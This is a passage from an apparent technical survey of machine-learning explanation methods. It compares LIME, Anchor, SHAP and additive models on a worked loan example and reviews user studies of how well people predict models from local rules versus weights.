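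Rules and additive terms suit different models. A tree that reproduces the loan model's scores exactly has to split on credit history in three separate branches and has six possible endings. An additive model needs only one term for credit history. If ten yes/no features each add their own amount to the score, a tree may need 1,024 endings, while an additive model needs ten terms and a constant. Rules work better for a bonus that applies only when three conditions hold together. One rule can express that bonus, but no sum of one-feature and two-feature terms can reproduce it exactly.

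Rules in a decision set can also overlap and give opposite answers, so the model needs a method for settling conflicts, and the reader has to know that method. A tree avoids this problem because every input follows a single path.

### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin argued for using such models in a 2019 paper, *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models*. She argued that an explanation that agreed with a black box on every input would make the black box unnecessary. A simpler explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the person relying on it may not know where. She also argued that a readable model can often match a black box in accuracy when the data has meaningful features. She concluded that people should use readable models for high-stakes decisions such as bail or medical treatment.

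The additive surrogate of the loan model supports the first argument, since it is wrong about B and its terms don't show the error. The argument is weaker against an explanation with explicit limits, such as A's anchor, which is correct for everyone it covers and doesn't apply to anyone else. SHAP doesn't fit the argument neatly either, because its scores can be exactly right about averages and still mislead someone who wants to know the effect of a change.

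The second argument has considerable support on tabular data. Lou and colleagues compared four kinds of model on ten data sets and divided each model's error by the error of an additive model without pairwise interactions.

| Model | Average error, regression | Average error, classification |
|---|---|---|
| Linear or logistic regression | 1.52 | 1.79 |
| Additive, no pairs | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Additive with pairs | 0.84 | 0.81 |
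| Random forest | 0.83 | 0.79 |

On average, the additive model with pairs was almost as accurate as the random forest. On a letter-recognition task, however, its error rate was 8.6%, against 6.2% for the forest. On five of the ten data sets it also used 1,000 pair terms, more than anyone would read. These results show that a sum of simple terms can be accurate, but they are weaker evidence that a readable number of terms is enough. The pneumonia model is better evidence for that. With only 56 terms, it had an AUC of 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest. (AUC is the chance that the model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor.)

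The main reply to Rudin is that being able to inspect every term does not make a large model understandable. Caruana and colleagues also built a model that predicts hospital readmissions from 3,956 features. It had 4,456 terms, which they acknowledge is too many for experts to examine carefully. They therefore sort the terms by how much each contributes to a given patient's prediction, since often fewer than 100 matter for any one patient.

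A shortened list of terms loses some of the exactness, though. For one patient with a 93% predicted risk of readmission, Caruana and colleagues show the six largest terms, which add up to about 1.54 on the log-odds scale. On that scale, 93% is about 4.9 above the average risk of 9%, so the six terms account for roughly a third of the difference. Each number is correct, but the reader has to trust the thousands of terms that are not shown.

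A model with a high degree of interaction between features can still be readable. Bordt and von Luxburg give the example of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by looking up the most similar training examples. The classifier is extremely complicated when written as a sum of terms, but a person can understand a prediction by looking at those examples.

Images and text are difficult for additive models, which need features that have the same meaning in every input. The brightness of one pixel does not meet this requirement, because the pixel may show a dog's ear in one photograph and the sky in the next. LIME can use patches of similar pixels because it explains one photograph at a time, but those patches have no counterparts in other photographs, so no shape function can describe them. Words keep more of their meaning from one text to another, but a vocabulary has thousands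 of them, and even a short phrase such as "not bad" needs a pair term.

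## The argument that local rules are easier to simulate

LIME, Anchor, SHAP and explainable boosting machines can all explain a single prediction, but they differ on the other questions about locality.

| Question | LIME | Anchor | SHAP | Explainable boosting machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope: one prediction or all of them? | one | one | one, though averages give a global ranking | both |
| Reference distribution: which inputs does the method sample or compare with? | altered copies, with more weight on close ones | altered copies that meet the rule's conditions | a background, usually the whole population | none, apart from the training data |
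| Region of validity: where does the explanation describe the model correctly? | around the input, as far as the weighted sum fits | wherever the conditions hold, with some exceptions | no region, because the scores divide up a single difference | everywhere |
| Disclosure: can the reader tell where that is? | no | yes, from the conditions | there is no region to show | yes |

The case that Ribeiro and colleagues make for Anchor in their 2018 paper rests mostly on the last two rows. It has four premises:

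1. A complex model is easier to describe accurately in a small region than everywhere at once.
2. People apply an explanation correctly only if they can tell whether a new input lies in its region.
3. They can tell this from a rule's conditions but not from a list of weights.
4. Checking conditions takes less effort than adding up weights.

The main example is a neural network that labels sentences as positive or negative. It labelled "This movie is not bad" positive, and the anchor was the words "not" and "bad". For a second sentence, which it labelled negative, the anchor was "not" and "good".

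### Describing a model in a small region

In the loan model, no sum of single-feature terms gives the right score for all eight applicants, because the effect of debt depends on income. Looking at one income group at a time removes this interaction. Among applicants with a low income, the score is exactly 0.1, plus 0.3 for a good credit history. Among those with a high income, it is the same sum plus 0.5 for low debt. Similarly, the word "not" has no single effect on the network's output, but its effect is predictable in sentences that also contain "bad".

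A model's behavior is not always simpler in a smaller region. Always answering "reject" is right for 75% of all applicants but only 50% of those with low debt. An anchor near a decision boundary may need nine conditions, and *s-LIME* found that LIME may return only zero coefficients when its kernel is very narrow. The premise therefore holds for well-chosen regions, which Anchor searches for and LIME does not.

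### Knowing where an explanation applies

B's LIME weights at p = 0.9 are right for every applicant with a low income but wrong for two applicants with a high income. LIME's weights for the sentences have the same problem. LIME gives "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad", so a reader might wrongly expect "not" to push the second sentence towards a positive label too.

Knowing the region isn't strictly necessary, though, since A's weights at the same width happen to give the right decision for all eight applicants.

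Ribeiro and colleagues tested how much the region matters in practice by simulating two kinds of LIME user on three data sets and three types of model. One user applied each explanation to every test input. The other answered only when LIME's weighted sum gave a probability above a threshold, which the researchers tuned until this user was as precise as an Anchor user. The table shows the average percentages per explanation for boosted trees.

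| Data set | Anchor's precision | LIME's precision, used everywhere | Anchor's coverage | LIME's coverage, tuned threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 96.2 | 81.0 | 9.7 | 20.2 |
| Reoffending | 94.8 | 71.7 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Loans | 99.3 | 79.9 | 28.4 | 9.1 |

Across the nine combinations of data and model, LIME was right between 66% and 81% of the time when applied to every input. With the tuned threshold, it covered more inputs than Anchor at the same precision in five of the nine. LIME's weights therefore held about as much usable information as the anchors for a user who knew when to rely on them. A real user could not know when to do so, because the researchers tuned the threshold on the test data, and the best value varied from 67% to 91%.

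Anyone can check whether an applicant has a low income, or whether a sentence contains "not" and "bad", but no one can tell from these conditions which copies Anchor used to test the rule. For the movie sentence, Anchor replaced the other words with words of the same part of speech, so every copy had the same length and a similar structure. "The acting was bad and I could not finish it" also meets the conditions, but it differs from the copies in length and structure, so the 95% guarantee doesn't cover it. "This movie is not bad, but it is not good either" meets the conditions of both anchors, which predict opposite labels. Siala and colleagues found such conflicts on all three of the data sets above.

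Weights can also come with a stated region where they apply. Havasi and colleagues did this with boxes. *Trust Regions for Explanations via Black-Box Probabilistic Certification* (Dhurandhar, Haldar and colleagues, 2024) looks for the largest cube centred on the input in which an explanation such as LIME's stays accurate enough. The method runs the model at sampled points inside a cube, then tries a larger cube if the explanation is accurate enough at every point and a smaller one if it fails at any.

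*Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) makes the region an explanation covers part of the explanation. In the paper's interest-rate example, the weights add up to 8% for an applicant with a low debt ratio and a short credit history, and to 14%, −14% and −8% for the other three combinations of these two features. A reader can therefore work out that the explanation covers only people with a low debt ratio and a short history, as a two-condition rule would.

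### The effort of using an explanation

A reader makes two checks to use A's anchor. To use A's LIME weights at p = 0.9, the reader starts with −0.305, adds as many as three weights, and compares the total with 0.5. For an applicant with a high income, high debt and a good history, the total is −0.305 + 0.45 + 0.3 = 0.445, so the answer is "reject". A reader who rounds the numbers to −0.3, 0.5 and 0.3 gets 0.5 and wrongly answers "approve".

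Some sets of weights require less arithmetic. If LIME explains A's decision instead of the score, the weights are 0.9 for income, 0.9 for debt and 0 for history, with a constant of −0.81. A reader can quickly see from these weights that they only need to check whether income and debt are both favourable.

Rules can also be long, especially when they have to be precise. Koriche and colleagues describe an approved loan for which a rule without exceptions needs six conditions, while a rule with two conditions is wrong for 2% of the people it covers. *ReasonX* (2026) reports that raising the confidence required of Anchor made its rules longer, so they took more effort to use, and also made them cover fewer inputs.

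*Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations* (Koriche and Bounia, 2026) cites psychological research which found that people can process only about four or five interacting variables at a time. This limit probably matters less for rules than for weights, because a reader can check a rule's conditions one by one and stop at the first that fails, but has to keep a running total when adding up weights.

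### From covered inputs to the whole model

If the premises hold, people who use a rule only where it applies should predict the model accurately on those inputs. It doesn't follow that they will predict the whole model better. Suppose that a person must predict the output for every input. Then

accuracy = c·q + (1 − c)·g

where c is the coverage of the explanation, q is its precision and g is the person's accuracy on the inputs it does not cover. With c = 0.2, q = 0.95 and g = 0.6, the accuracy is 0.19 + 0.48 = 0.67. A global explanation that gives the right answer for 75% of all inputs would do better, even though it is much less precise than the rule. To match it, the rule needs a coverage of

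c = (0.75 − g)/(q − g) = 0.15/0.35 ≈ 0.43

On the income data, the simulated user who applied LIME to every input was right 81% of the time. The average anchor covered 9.7% of inputs with a precision of 96.2%, so someone who had one such anchor and guessed at random on the other inputs would be right about 54% of the time. To reach 81%, this person would have to be right on about 79% of the uncovered inputs. The comparison favours LIME somewhat, because the simulated user never makes a mistake in adding up the weights.

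An explanation may also affect g, because people may draw conclusions from it about inputs it doesn't cover. A reader might take A's anchor to mean that the bank approves only applicants with a high income and low debt. The anchor doesn't imply this, but it happens to be true, so the reader would be right about all six uncovered applicants. The same misreading of B's anchor, that a high income is enough for approval, is wrong for half of the uncovered applicants. An experiment that forces people to answer can therefore reward a misunderstanding. An experiment that counts only confident answers avoids some of this, but it measures q and doesn't take coverage into account.

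### Using several rules

A person who sees more than one anchor can cover more of the model. Three are enough for all eight loan applicants:

- If income is low, reject. (four applicants)
- If debt is high, reject. (four applicants, two of whom also have a low income)
- If income is high and debt is low, approve. (two applicants)

If we explain three of the eight applicants at random, a person has only about a 30% chance of seeing all three rules, assuming that Anchor picks the two rejection rules equally often for applicants who meet both. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore choose which explanations to show with a procedure called submodular pick, which repeatedly adds the explanation that covers the most inputs not yet covered.

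Ribeiro and colleagues tested this in *Nothing Else Matters* (2016) with aLIME, an early version of Anchor. It looked for the shortest rule that was precise enough, instead of the one with the largest coverage. They trained boosted trees on two data sets, one about income and the other about whether hospital patients would return within 30 days, later or never. They generated explanations for one part of the data and applied them to another. An aLIME rule covered the inputs that met its conditions, while a LIME explanation covered the inputs within a certain distance of the one it explained. They varied this distance to see how precision changed with coverage.

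aLIME was more precise than LIME at every level of coverage. The difference was larger on the hospital data, which has more features and where distance is a poorer guide to similarity. aLIME also kept its advantage when the simulated user saw several explanations. Choosing explanations with submodular pick instead of at random greatly increased coverage at the same precision, and just two rules covered 65% of the income data and 81% of the hospital data. In the formula above, a coverage of 65% with q = 0.95 and g = 0.6 gives an accuracy of about 0.83, which beats the global explanation.

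These results probably overstate aLIME's advantage over LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that both data sets suited aLIME, because the models behave simply over much of the input space. In their 2018 experiments, they needed ten well-chosen anchors to cover about half of the inputs. The distance cut-off also put LIME at a disadvantage. In 2018 they found that this cut-off gave strictly worse results than a threshold on LIME's predicted probability, and that with the probability threshold neither method had clearly better coverage.

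Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin expected real people to do as well with aLIME as the simulated user did, because a rule's conditions make it clear when the rule applies. This is an assumption about how people read rules, which a simulation cannot test.

### Separating locality from form

Sarpong and Commey describe LIME and Anchor as "a local linear model versus a local rule". Both methods explain the model's behaviour around one input, but they differ in the form of the explanation and in whether the reader can see which inputs it applies to. If people predict a model better with Anchor than with LIME, either difference could be the reason. The result would not show that local explanations are better than global ones, because both methods are local.

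| | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Local, region stated | Anchor | LIME's weights with a box or a trust region |
| Local, region not stated | a short decision tree fitted near one input | LIME |
| Global | a decision set | a linear or additive model |

An experiment that tests the effect of locality alone should keep the form of the explanations the same. It could compare anchors with a decision set that describes the same black-box model, or local weights with one global weighted sum. An experiment that tests form alone could compare B's anchor, "if income is low, reject", with B's LIME weights and a note that they hold only for applicants with a low income. An experiment that tests the effect of stating where an explanation holds could give some people these weights with the note and others the weights without it. The explanations in each experiment should be about equally long and,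 except in a test of locality, cover the same inputs.

The definitions by Fossemò and colleagues suit the first comparison, because they change only the region. Koriche and Bounia do the same with sets of features. For an input x and a set of features K, they define

local relevance = the probability that f(z) = f(x), where z is a random input with the same values as x on K

The global relevance of K is the average of its local relevance over random inputs x. In the loan model, income alone has a local relevance of 1 for B and 1/2 for A, and a global relevance of 3/4. Income and debt together have a relevance of 1 for everyone. So one feature is enough to explain B's rejection, but explaining the whole model takes two.

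To make predictions from a global set, a reader also has to know the decision for each combination of values. Income and debt have four combinations, but five features with four values each have 1,024. A global explanation of this kind can therefore be as accurate as a local one but much harder to use.

### When a local explanation is informative

*Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) starts with the set of functions that a person thinks the model could be. The model's prediction for an input x rules out some of these functions, and an explanation may rule out more. The paper calls the explanation informative if it leaves a less complex set of functions than the prediction alone does. It measures complexity with Rademacher complexity, which is how well the functions in a set can fit random labels.

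With three yes/no features, there are 256 possible ways to decide on the eight loan applicants. Knowing that the bank rejected B leaves 128. B's anchor also settles the decision for the three other applicants with a low income, which leaves 16.

An anchor with a precision of 1 has no exceptions. Günther and colleagues proved that such an anchor is informative even about decision trees of unlimited depth, provided that the rule covers a positive share of the data. If the precision is below 1, as Anchor normally allows, the anchor is informative only about trees of limited depth. A deep enough tree can place its exceptions in very small regions around any finite set of inputs, so the anchor does not determine the output for any of them. SHAP scores are also informative about trees of limited depth but not about trees of unlimited depth, or about additive models whose shape functions are trees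 of unlimited depth.

The negative result for anchors weakens Ribeiro and colleagues' argument less than it seems to. If a rule has a precision of 95%, someone who applies it to random inputs that it covers will be right 95% of the time, however complex the model is. The definition of informativeness is stricter because the exceptions may be exactly the inputs the person has to predict. That standard suits an applicant who wants to contest one decision, but a simulation test measures average accuracy.

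Günther and colleagues also studied explanations that give the model's slope at x, which they say LIME approximates. These explanations are not informative, even for functions whose slopes have an upper limit, but they become informative if the developer also guarantees that the slope changes only gradually within a stated distance of x. A guarantee about a region can make weights informative too, which suggests that the advantage of an exact anchor comes from its region rather than its if-then form.

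### Checking explanations with very small regions

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider an outside auditor who wants to check such a guarantee but cannot run the model, and sees only its predictions and explanations for randomly drawn inputs. To test an explanation, the auditor needs to see other inputs from the region it covers. They prove that the number of inputs the auditor may need grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, where λ is the smallest share of the data that any of the explanations covers.

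A's anchor covers a quarter of all applicants, so 400 cases would include about 100 to test it on. On the reoffending data, the average anchor for the neural network covered only 1.1% of inputs, so it would take about 9,000 cases to find 100 that it covered.

Regions can be far smaller when there are many features. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg give an example in which the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model gives one answer on the middle sphere and the opposite answer on the other two. For any point on the outer sphere and any linear explanation applied to a ball around it, either the explanation is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball, or the ball contains at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, where d is the number of features. That limit is about one input in 20,000 with 10 features and one in 1.2 billion with 20.

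They think auditors can check anchors for tables with few features, but not anchors for images, whose regions consist mostly of unrealistic composite pictures. An auditor with more access to the model might get around this, for example by generating inputs inside the region. Someone who has only the explanations of past decisions cannot do this, and a rule that covers 1.1% of cases would help them with only about one new case in 90.

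## Experiments that compare rules with weights

In 2018, Ribeiro and colleagues tested their argument for Anchor on 26 students who had taken or were taking a machine-learning course. The students' predictions of the model were usually more precise with anchors than with LIME's weights. Later experiments used different designs and did not clearly reproduce that advantage.

### When people may decline to answer

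The students worked with two models for tabular data, one that predicted income and one that predicted reoffending. Each student looked through ten predictions without explanations, then saw one explanation, and later a second. After each of these three steps, the student predicted the model's output on ten random test inputs. Students who saw LIME explanations for one data set saw anchors for the other. The students also predicted how a question-answering system would respond to questions about two photographs.

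Ribeiro and colleagues asked the students to make a prediction only if they were very confident, and otherwise to choose "I don't know". Coverage here is the share of inputs on which a student chose to predict. The last column of the table is precision times coverage, roughly the share of all inputs that the students predicted correctly.

| Task | Explanations seen | Human precision (%) | Coverage (%) | Seconds per prediction | Correct, of all inputs (%) |
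|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | none | 54.8 | 79.6 | 29.8 | 44 |
| Income | one LIME | 68.3 | 89.2 | 28.5 | 61 |
| Income | one anchor | 100.0 | 43.1 | 13.0 | 43 |
| Income | two LIME | 89.9 | 78.5 | 37.8 | 71 |
| Income | two anchors | 87.4 | 62.3 | 10.5 | 54 |
| Reoffending | none | 83.1 | 63.5 | 35.7 | 53 |
| Reoffending | one LIME | 98.1 | 55.4 | 24.6 | 54 |
| Reoffending | one anchor | 97.8 | 24.6 | 14.4 | 24 |
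| Reoffending | two LIME | 72.9 | 63.1 | 24.4 | 46 |
| Reoffending | two anchors | 95.8 | 45.4 | 19.2 | 43 |
| First photograph | none | 61.5 | 39.8 | 18.7 | 24 |
| First photograph | one LIME | 57.5 | 71.5 | 8.6 | 41 |
| First photograph | one anchor | 93.0 | 31.9 | 5.4 | 30 |
| Second photograph | none | 68.4 | 30.8 | 13.9 | 21 |
| Second photograph | one LIME | 76.3 | 54.2 | 11.1 | 41 |
| Second photograph | one anchor | 98.9 | 27.3 | 3.7 | 27 |

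With anchors, precision was at least 93% in five of the six comparisons. With LIME it ranged from 57.5% to 98.1%, although LIME was slightly ahead in two comparisons. The overconfidence that Ribeiro and colleagues had predicted was clearest for the first photograph. After a LIME explanation, the students answered 71.5% of the questions, up from 39.8% before it, but a slightly smaller share of their answers was correct.

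Anchors were also faster every time. Part of the saving may come from quick "I don't know" answers, if the averages include them.

LIME does better in the last column in all six comparisons. Students with LIME made more correct predictions because they attempted many more. But on the income data, after one explanation, they got about 28% of all inputs wrong, while students with an anchor got none wrong.

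The samples were small. If half of the students used each method on each data set, the precision of 97.8% for one anchor on the reoffending data comes from about 32 predictions by 13 people. When the students saw a second LIME explanation, their precision rose from 68.3% to 89.9% on the income data but fell from 98.1% to 72.9% on the reoffending data, so the results may depend heavily on which explanations people happened to see.

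Guessing the true answers may also have helped participants, since the test inputs were random. Their precision on the reoffending data was already 83.1% without any explanation.

Of the 26 students, 21 preferred anchors, and 24 thought that anchors would make them more precise. The other two were in fact more precise with anchors too. Many said that applying a rule was easier than combining weights, especially with more than one explanation.

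### When people must answer every question

Hase and Bansal removed the option to decline. They recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics, and tested them in person. After they excluded three people and tested ten others a second time with a new data set and method, they had 39 tests with 2,166 predictions. The models were neural networks, one for income records and one for single sentences from movie reviews. Besides LIME and Anchor, the study included three other kinds of explanation:

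- a prototype model, which classifies an input by its most similar stored example
- a series of edits that leads from the input across the model's decision boundary
- a composite of all the other explanations

In the forward test, people studied 16 examples with the model's predictions and then predicted its output on 16 or 32 new inputs. They then studied the same examples with explanations added and predicted the model's output on the same new inputs again. They could not look back at the examples while predicting. In the counterfactual test, people predicted the output for edited inputs, first without and then with an explanation of the original prediction. The inputs in both tests were balanced so that neither knowing the true answers nor always answering "same as before" would help.

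The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. Each prediction counts twice, once under its data set and once under its type of test.

| Predictions included | Accuracy before (%) | Change with LIME | Change with Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, both tests | 70.74 | +11.25 ± 8.83 (p = .014) | +5.01 ± 8.58 (p = .234) |
| Reviews, both tests | 62.67 | +0.99 ± 9.58 (p = .834) | +1.71 ± 9.43 (p = .704) |
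| Forward, both data sets | 69.71 | +5.70 ± 9.05 (p = .197) | +0.86 ± 10.48 (p = .869) |
| Counterfactual, both data sets | 63.13 | +5.25 ± 10.59 (p = .309) | +5.66 ± 7.91 (p = .140) |

Of the two methods, only LIME gave a clear improvement, and only on the income data. Neither helped noticeably on the reviews. The prototype model did best in the counterfactual test, with a gain of 9.53 points (p = .032), but accuracy in its forward test fell by 2.64 points.

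These results do not show that LIME is better than Anchor. The difference between them on the income data is 6.2 points, with an interval from about −6 to +19 if we treat the two estimates as independent. Even LIME's gain over no explanation is less certain than its p-value alone would indicate, because Hase and Bansal compared five methods on two data sets, and a strict correction for ten comparisons would require a p-value below .005. For every method except the composite, they also stopped assigning new people once they had at least three complete tests on each data set.

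Seeing the same examples a second time might help people even without explanations, and no group did both rounds without explanations. Any such benefit was probably similar for LIME and Anchor, so it casts more doubt on the size of each gain than on the comparison between them.

### Where an explanation helped and where it failed

Two edited reviews illustrate what people could learn from an explanation. The first review said that a film "pretty much sucks" but has a funny moment or two, and the model labelled it positive. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment" and a weight of −0.23 to "sucks". The edit kept the first two words and replaced "sucks" with a similar word, "bothers", among other changes. A reader could infer that the label would stay positive. Five of the six answers from people with LIME or prototype explanations were correct, up from three without explanations.

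The second review described "a bittersweet film", and the model again labelled it positive. The edit changed "bittersweet" to "teary", "rich" to "vibrant" and "human" to "devoid", which turned the label negative. Only 7 of 13 answers were correct after people saw explanations, and no method improved on the first round. The anchor was the single word "bittersweet", so it no longer applied after the edit.

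LIME was no more useful here. It gave a weight smaller than 0.04 to each of five words, including all three that the edit changed, and its baseline was 0.91. Its weighted sum would therefore have stayed clearly positive after the edit.

People could still have used the anchor to make a good guess, because the screening test had checked that they understood how Hase and Bansal balanced the data. They knew that half of the edits changed the output. A sensible strategy was to answer "same" if the anchor's conditions still held and "changed" if any of them failed. Suppose that a rule without exceptions uses three of twelve features and that an edit changes two features at random. The chance that the edit leaves all three conditions alone is

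(9/12) × (8/11) ≈ 0.55

The strategy is right about every edit that changes the output, because such an edit must break a condition. It is also right about at least 55% of the edits that leave the output the same. The two kinds of edit are equally common, so its accuracy is at least 77%, compared with 50% for guessing. It would have given the correct answer for "teary", but partly by relying on knowledge of how often edits change the output, which someone who met the model outside the experiment would not have.

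Ratings again predicted people's accuracy poorly. On the income data, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change of between −2.6 and +5.3 points in the chance of a correct prediction, similar to the result for movie reviews. For the reviews, people rated LIME 4.78 out of 7 on average and Anchor 3.86, although Anchor improved accuracy slightly more. The composite explanations had the second-highest rating on both data sets, but raised accuracy on the income data by only 0.33 points.

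### How coverage can reconcile the two studies

Human precision, which Ribeiro and colleagues measured, ignores the inputs that people declined, while Hase and Bansal's accuracy counts every input.

We can estimate what would have happened in the 2018 study if the students had been required to answer. Suppose that they would have guessed correctly half of the time on the inputs they declined. The accuracy formula from the previous section then gives these percentages:

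| Task | LIME | Anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Income, one explanation | 66 | 72 |
| Income, two explanations | 81 | 73 |
| Reoffending, one explanation | 77 | 62 |
| Reoffending, two explanations | 64 | 71 |

Each method wins twice, and would still do so if the students had guessed correctly 70% of the time, although all the percentages would be higher. So the consistently high precision of anchors in the first study is compatible with the lack of a clear advantage in the second.

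The two studies also differ in how much people had to remember. In the 2018 study, the students had only one or two explanations to apply. In Hase and Bansal's forward test, participants had 16, and some said they found it hard to retain what they had learned. In the 2018 simulations, an average anchor for a neural network on the income data covered 7.6% of inputs. If 16 such rules overlapped only by chance, they would cover about 72% of inputs. Real anchors probably overlap more and so cover less, but someone who remembered all 16 might still have had a rule for many of the test inputs.

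Hase and Bansal did not use submodular pick to choose explanations that cover different inputs, because their other methods have no comparable notion of coverage. They acknowledge that LIME and Anchor might do better in forward tests with explanations chosen this way.

### Explaining detectors of machine-generated text

*An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) compared LIME, Anchor and SHAP on three detectors that distinguish text written by a language model from text written by a person. People can guess which words should matter in a movie review, but they have much less intuition about how these detectors work.

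Schoenegger and colleagues recruited 36 students with a background in computer science in March and April 2024. Of these, 27 had never worked with explanation methods. Each person used one method with one detector, so each of the nine combinations had four people. The design followed Hase and Bansal's forward test, and people had to predict the detector's label even if they thought it was wrong. To make the task feasible, the researchers paired each explained document with a test document that had a similar explanation.

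| Method | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | p-value | Rating for "understand why" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1 | 64.4 | .006 | 3.60 |
| Anchor | 69.4 | 69.9 | 1.000 | 2.57 |
| SHAP | 75.5 | 77.8 | .551 | 3.06 |

Accuracy fell by 9.7 percentage points (13.12% in relative terms) after people saw LIME explanations, and it fell for all three detectors. Yet people rated LIME highest on all three questions about usefulness, including whether the explanations would help them predict the detector.

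The p-value probably overstates the certainty of LIME's result, which comes from only 12 people answering for 18 documents each. Of those 216 answers, 160 were correct before the explanations and 139 after. The test assumes that the answers are independent, but a few people who misread their explanations could account for much of the fall.

The fall also doesn't show that explaining with weights is harmful, because SHAP gives people weights too. LIME's weights may have been less accurate here. Schoenegger and colleagues checked this with documents that mixed sentences by people and language models. The word with the largest weight came from a source that matched the detector's label in 69.2% of cases for SHAP, 54.6% for LIME and 56.5% for random weights. LIME's explanations also varied greatly between runs. But LIME had not failed completely, since removing the first few words in its ranking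 affected the detectors slightly more than removing the first few in SHAP's. The explanations also differed in length, as LIME showed ten words and SHAP scored every word.

Schoenegger and colleagues used weaker anchors than usual because Anchor, with its default settings, often failed to finish a single document within an hour. They lowered the required precision from 0.95 to 0.75 and limited the number of samples. Even so, the rules contained information that people apparently didn't use. For a third of the test documents, the researchers had chosen pairs that shared an anchor and received the same label. Someone who recognised and applied those rules would have been right about all of these documents. Accuracy rose by half a point from 69.4%, whereas applying the rules to these documents alone would have raised it to about 80% if people's earlier mistakes were spread evenly over all the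 test documents.

The results for individual detectors loosely fit the idea that coverage matters. For one detector, the paired documents shared an average of 0.89 anchors, compared with 0.33 and 0.28 for the others. Anchor users improved most on that detector, from 70.8% to 76.4%. With four people and a p-value of .344, this could easily be due to chance.

### Rules that describe several predictions

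Menon, Zaman and Srivastava (2023) built *MaNtLE*, a language model that describes several predictions at once. It receives about ten inputs with a classifier's predictions and writes an if-then sentence about them. To train it, they generated about 200,000 artificial classification tasks with known explanations.

A study of 23 crowd workers compared explanations written as sentences with LIME and Anchor. The workers predicted the outputs of five-feature income models on new and edited inputs, before and after seeing explanations.

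| Explanation | Predictions improved (%) | Predictions worsened (%) | No change (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaNtLE | 46 | 19 | 35 |
| Anchor | 19 | 31 | 50 |
| LIME | 15 | 38 | 47 |

Anchor did somewhat better than LIME, but both worsened predictions more often than they improved them. Menon and colleagues report no significance test for this comparison and describe the paper as work in progress. The percentages count how often predictions got better or worse, so they are not comparable with the accuracy gains in the other studies.

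MaNtLE's lead suggests that a rule about a group may be easier to use than a rule built around one input, but the explanations also differed in other ways. MaNtLE's were written as ordinary sentences, and Menon and colleagues replaced words such as "seldom" with confidence values after workers in a pilot study found them hard to interpret. When a program applied the sentences to new people in the income data, they matched the model's prediction only about 55% to 57% of the time, so it is unclear how they helped the workers so often.

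In a separate survey, 25 people rated their overall preference for LIME at an average of 2.16 out of 5, and for MaNtLE at 3.44. They found anchors informative but disliked how few cases the rules covered. LIME received higher ratings in the studies by Hase and Bansal and by Schoenegger and colleagues, possibly because the participants had a technical background and found a list of weights less intimidating.

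### Missing information or unused information

If an explanation doesn't help people, it may lack the information they need, or they may fail to use it. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, Chen and colleagues tried to measure the information separately from people's ability to use it. They trained neural networks, which they call agents, to answer the same kind of question that people answer in a user study. If an agent scores well, the answer can be worked out from what it received, whether or not a person could do it.

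They applied this method to the income task from Hase and Bansal's study. The table gives the accuracy of people in that study and of agents trained on 16 or 1,000 examples.

| Who predicted | No explanation (%) | LIME (%) | Anchor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 70.7 | 81.9 | 75.8 |
| Agents, 16 examples | 82.3 | 94.2 | 89.2 |
| Agents, 1,000 examples | 88.7 | 100.0 | 93.7 |

The results give little reason to think that people made worse use of the explanations than the agents did. With 16 examples, an agent gained 11.9 points from LIME and 6.9 from Anchor, while people gained about 11 and 5. The agents were 12 to 13 points ahead of people with either explanation, but they were already about 12 points ahead without one.

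The comparison is also less direct than it looks in the table. Each agent received an explanation of the input it had to predict, whereas people in Hase and Bansal's forward test had seen explanations of other inputs. Hase and Bansal's percentages also combine the forward and counterfactual tests. The agents' LIME explanations included LIME's own prediction for the input, but their Anchor explanations gave the rule's conditions without the label that normally comes with them. When Chen and colleagues supplied only the LIME weights, the agent with 16 examples scored 86.3%, below the 89.2% for Anchor. With 1,000 examples, the weights were ahead again, at 96.3% to 93.7%. Which method scores higher therefore depends on what the agents receive and how many examples they learn from.

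Another of their experiments separated the information in an explanation from people's use of it more clearly, though it did not include Anchor. People saw the height, length and price of a piece of furniture, and had to say whether a greater length would raise a model's predicted price. Both people and agents received the explanation for that item. For each type of explanation, 20 crowd workers practised on 15 items with feedback before the test.

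With LIME, agents trained on 16 examples were right 94.5% of the time and people 69.4%. The LIME explanations contained the information needed to answer, and many, but not all, of the workers learned to use it. The agents scored 52.5% with SHAP values and 53.5% with the terms of an additive model, and people did no better than guessing with either. The poor results in those two conditions were mostly due to the explanations. The question was about the effect of a small change, which a SHAP value does not measure.

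Even an agent that correctly predicts how two methods rank does not explain the ranking. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) criticise studies that compare LIME with Anchor for the same reason. The explanations differ in too many ways at once, as the earlier comparison of form and locality also showed. They point out that Chen and colleagues found LIME best for counterfactual questions while Hase and Bansal found the prototype model best, and nobody knows why.

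Nofshin and colleagues kept the form of the explanation fixed, as a list of weights, and varied its properties. They first simulated users with specified limits, such as how much of an explanation a user could take in, and then tested the resulting hypotheses on people. Faithfulness to the model mattered for forward simulation, and robustness, meaning that similar inputs get similar explanations, mattered for counterfactual simulation. Whether shorter explanations helped depended on how much effort a user could put in. The simulated users most closely resembled the best-performing people, so this approach may be less informative about readers who struggle. No one has yet done the same for rules, where coverage would be an obvious property to vary.

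### Language models as stand-ins for readers

Researchers have also begun to replace human participants with language models, which can complete thousands of tests cheaply. Unlike Chen and colleagues' agents, a language model has learned a great deal about the task before it receives an explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested whether such a simulator relies on the explanation or on this prior knowledge.

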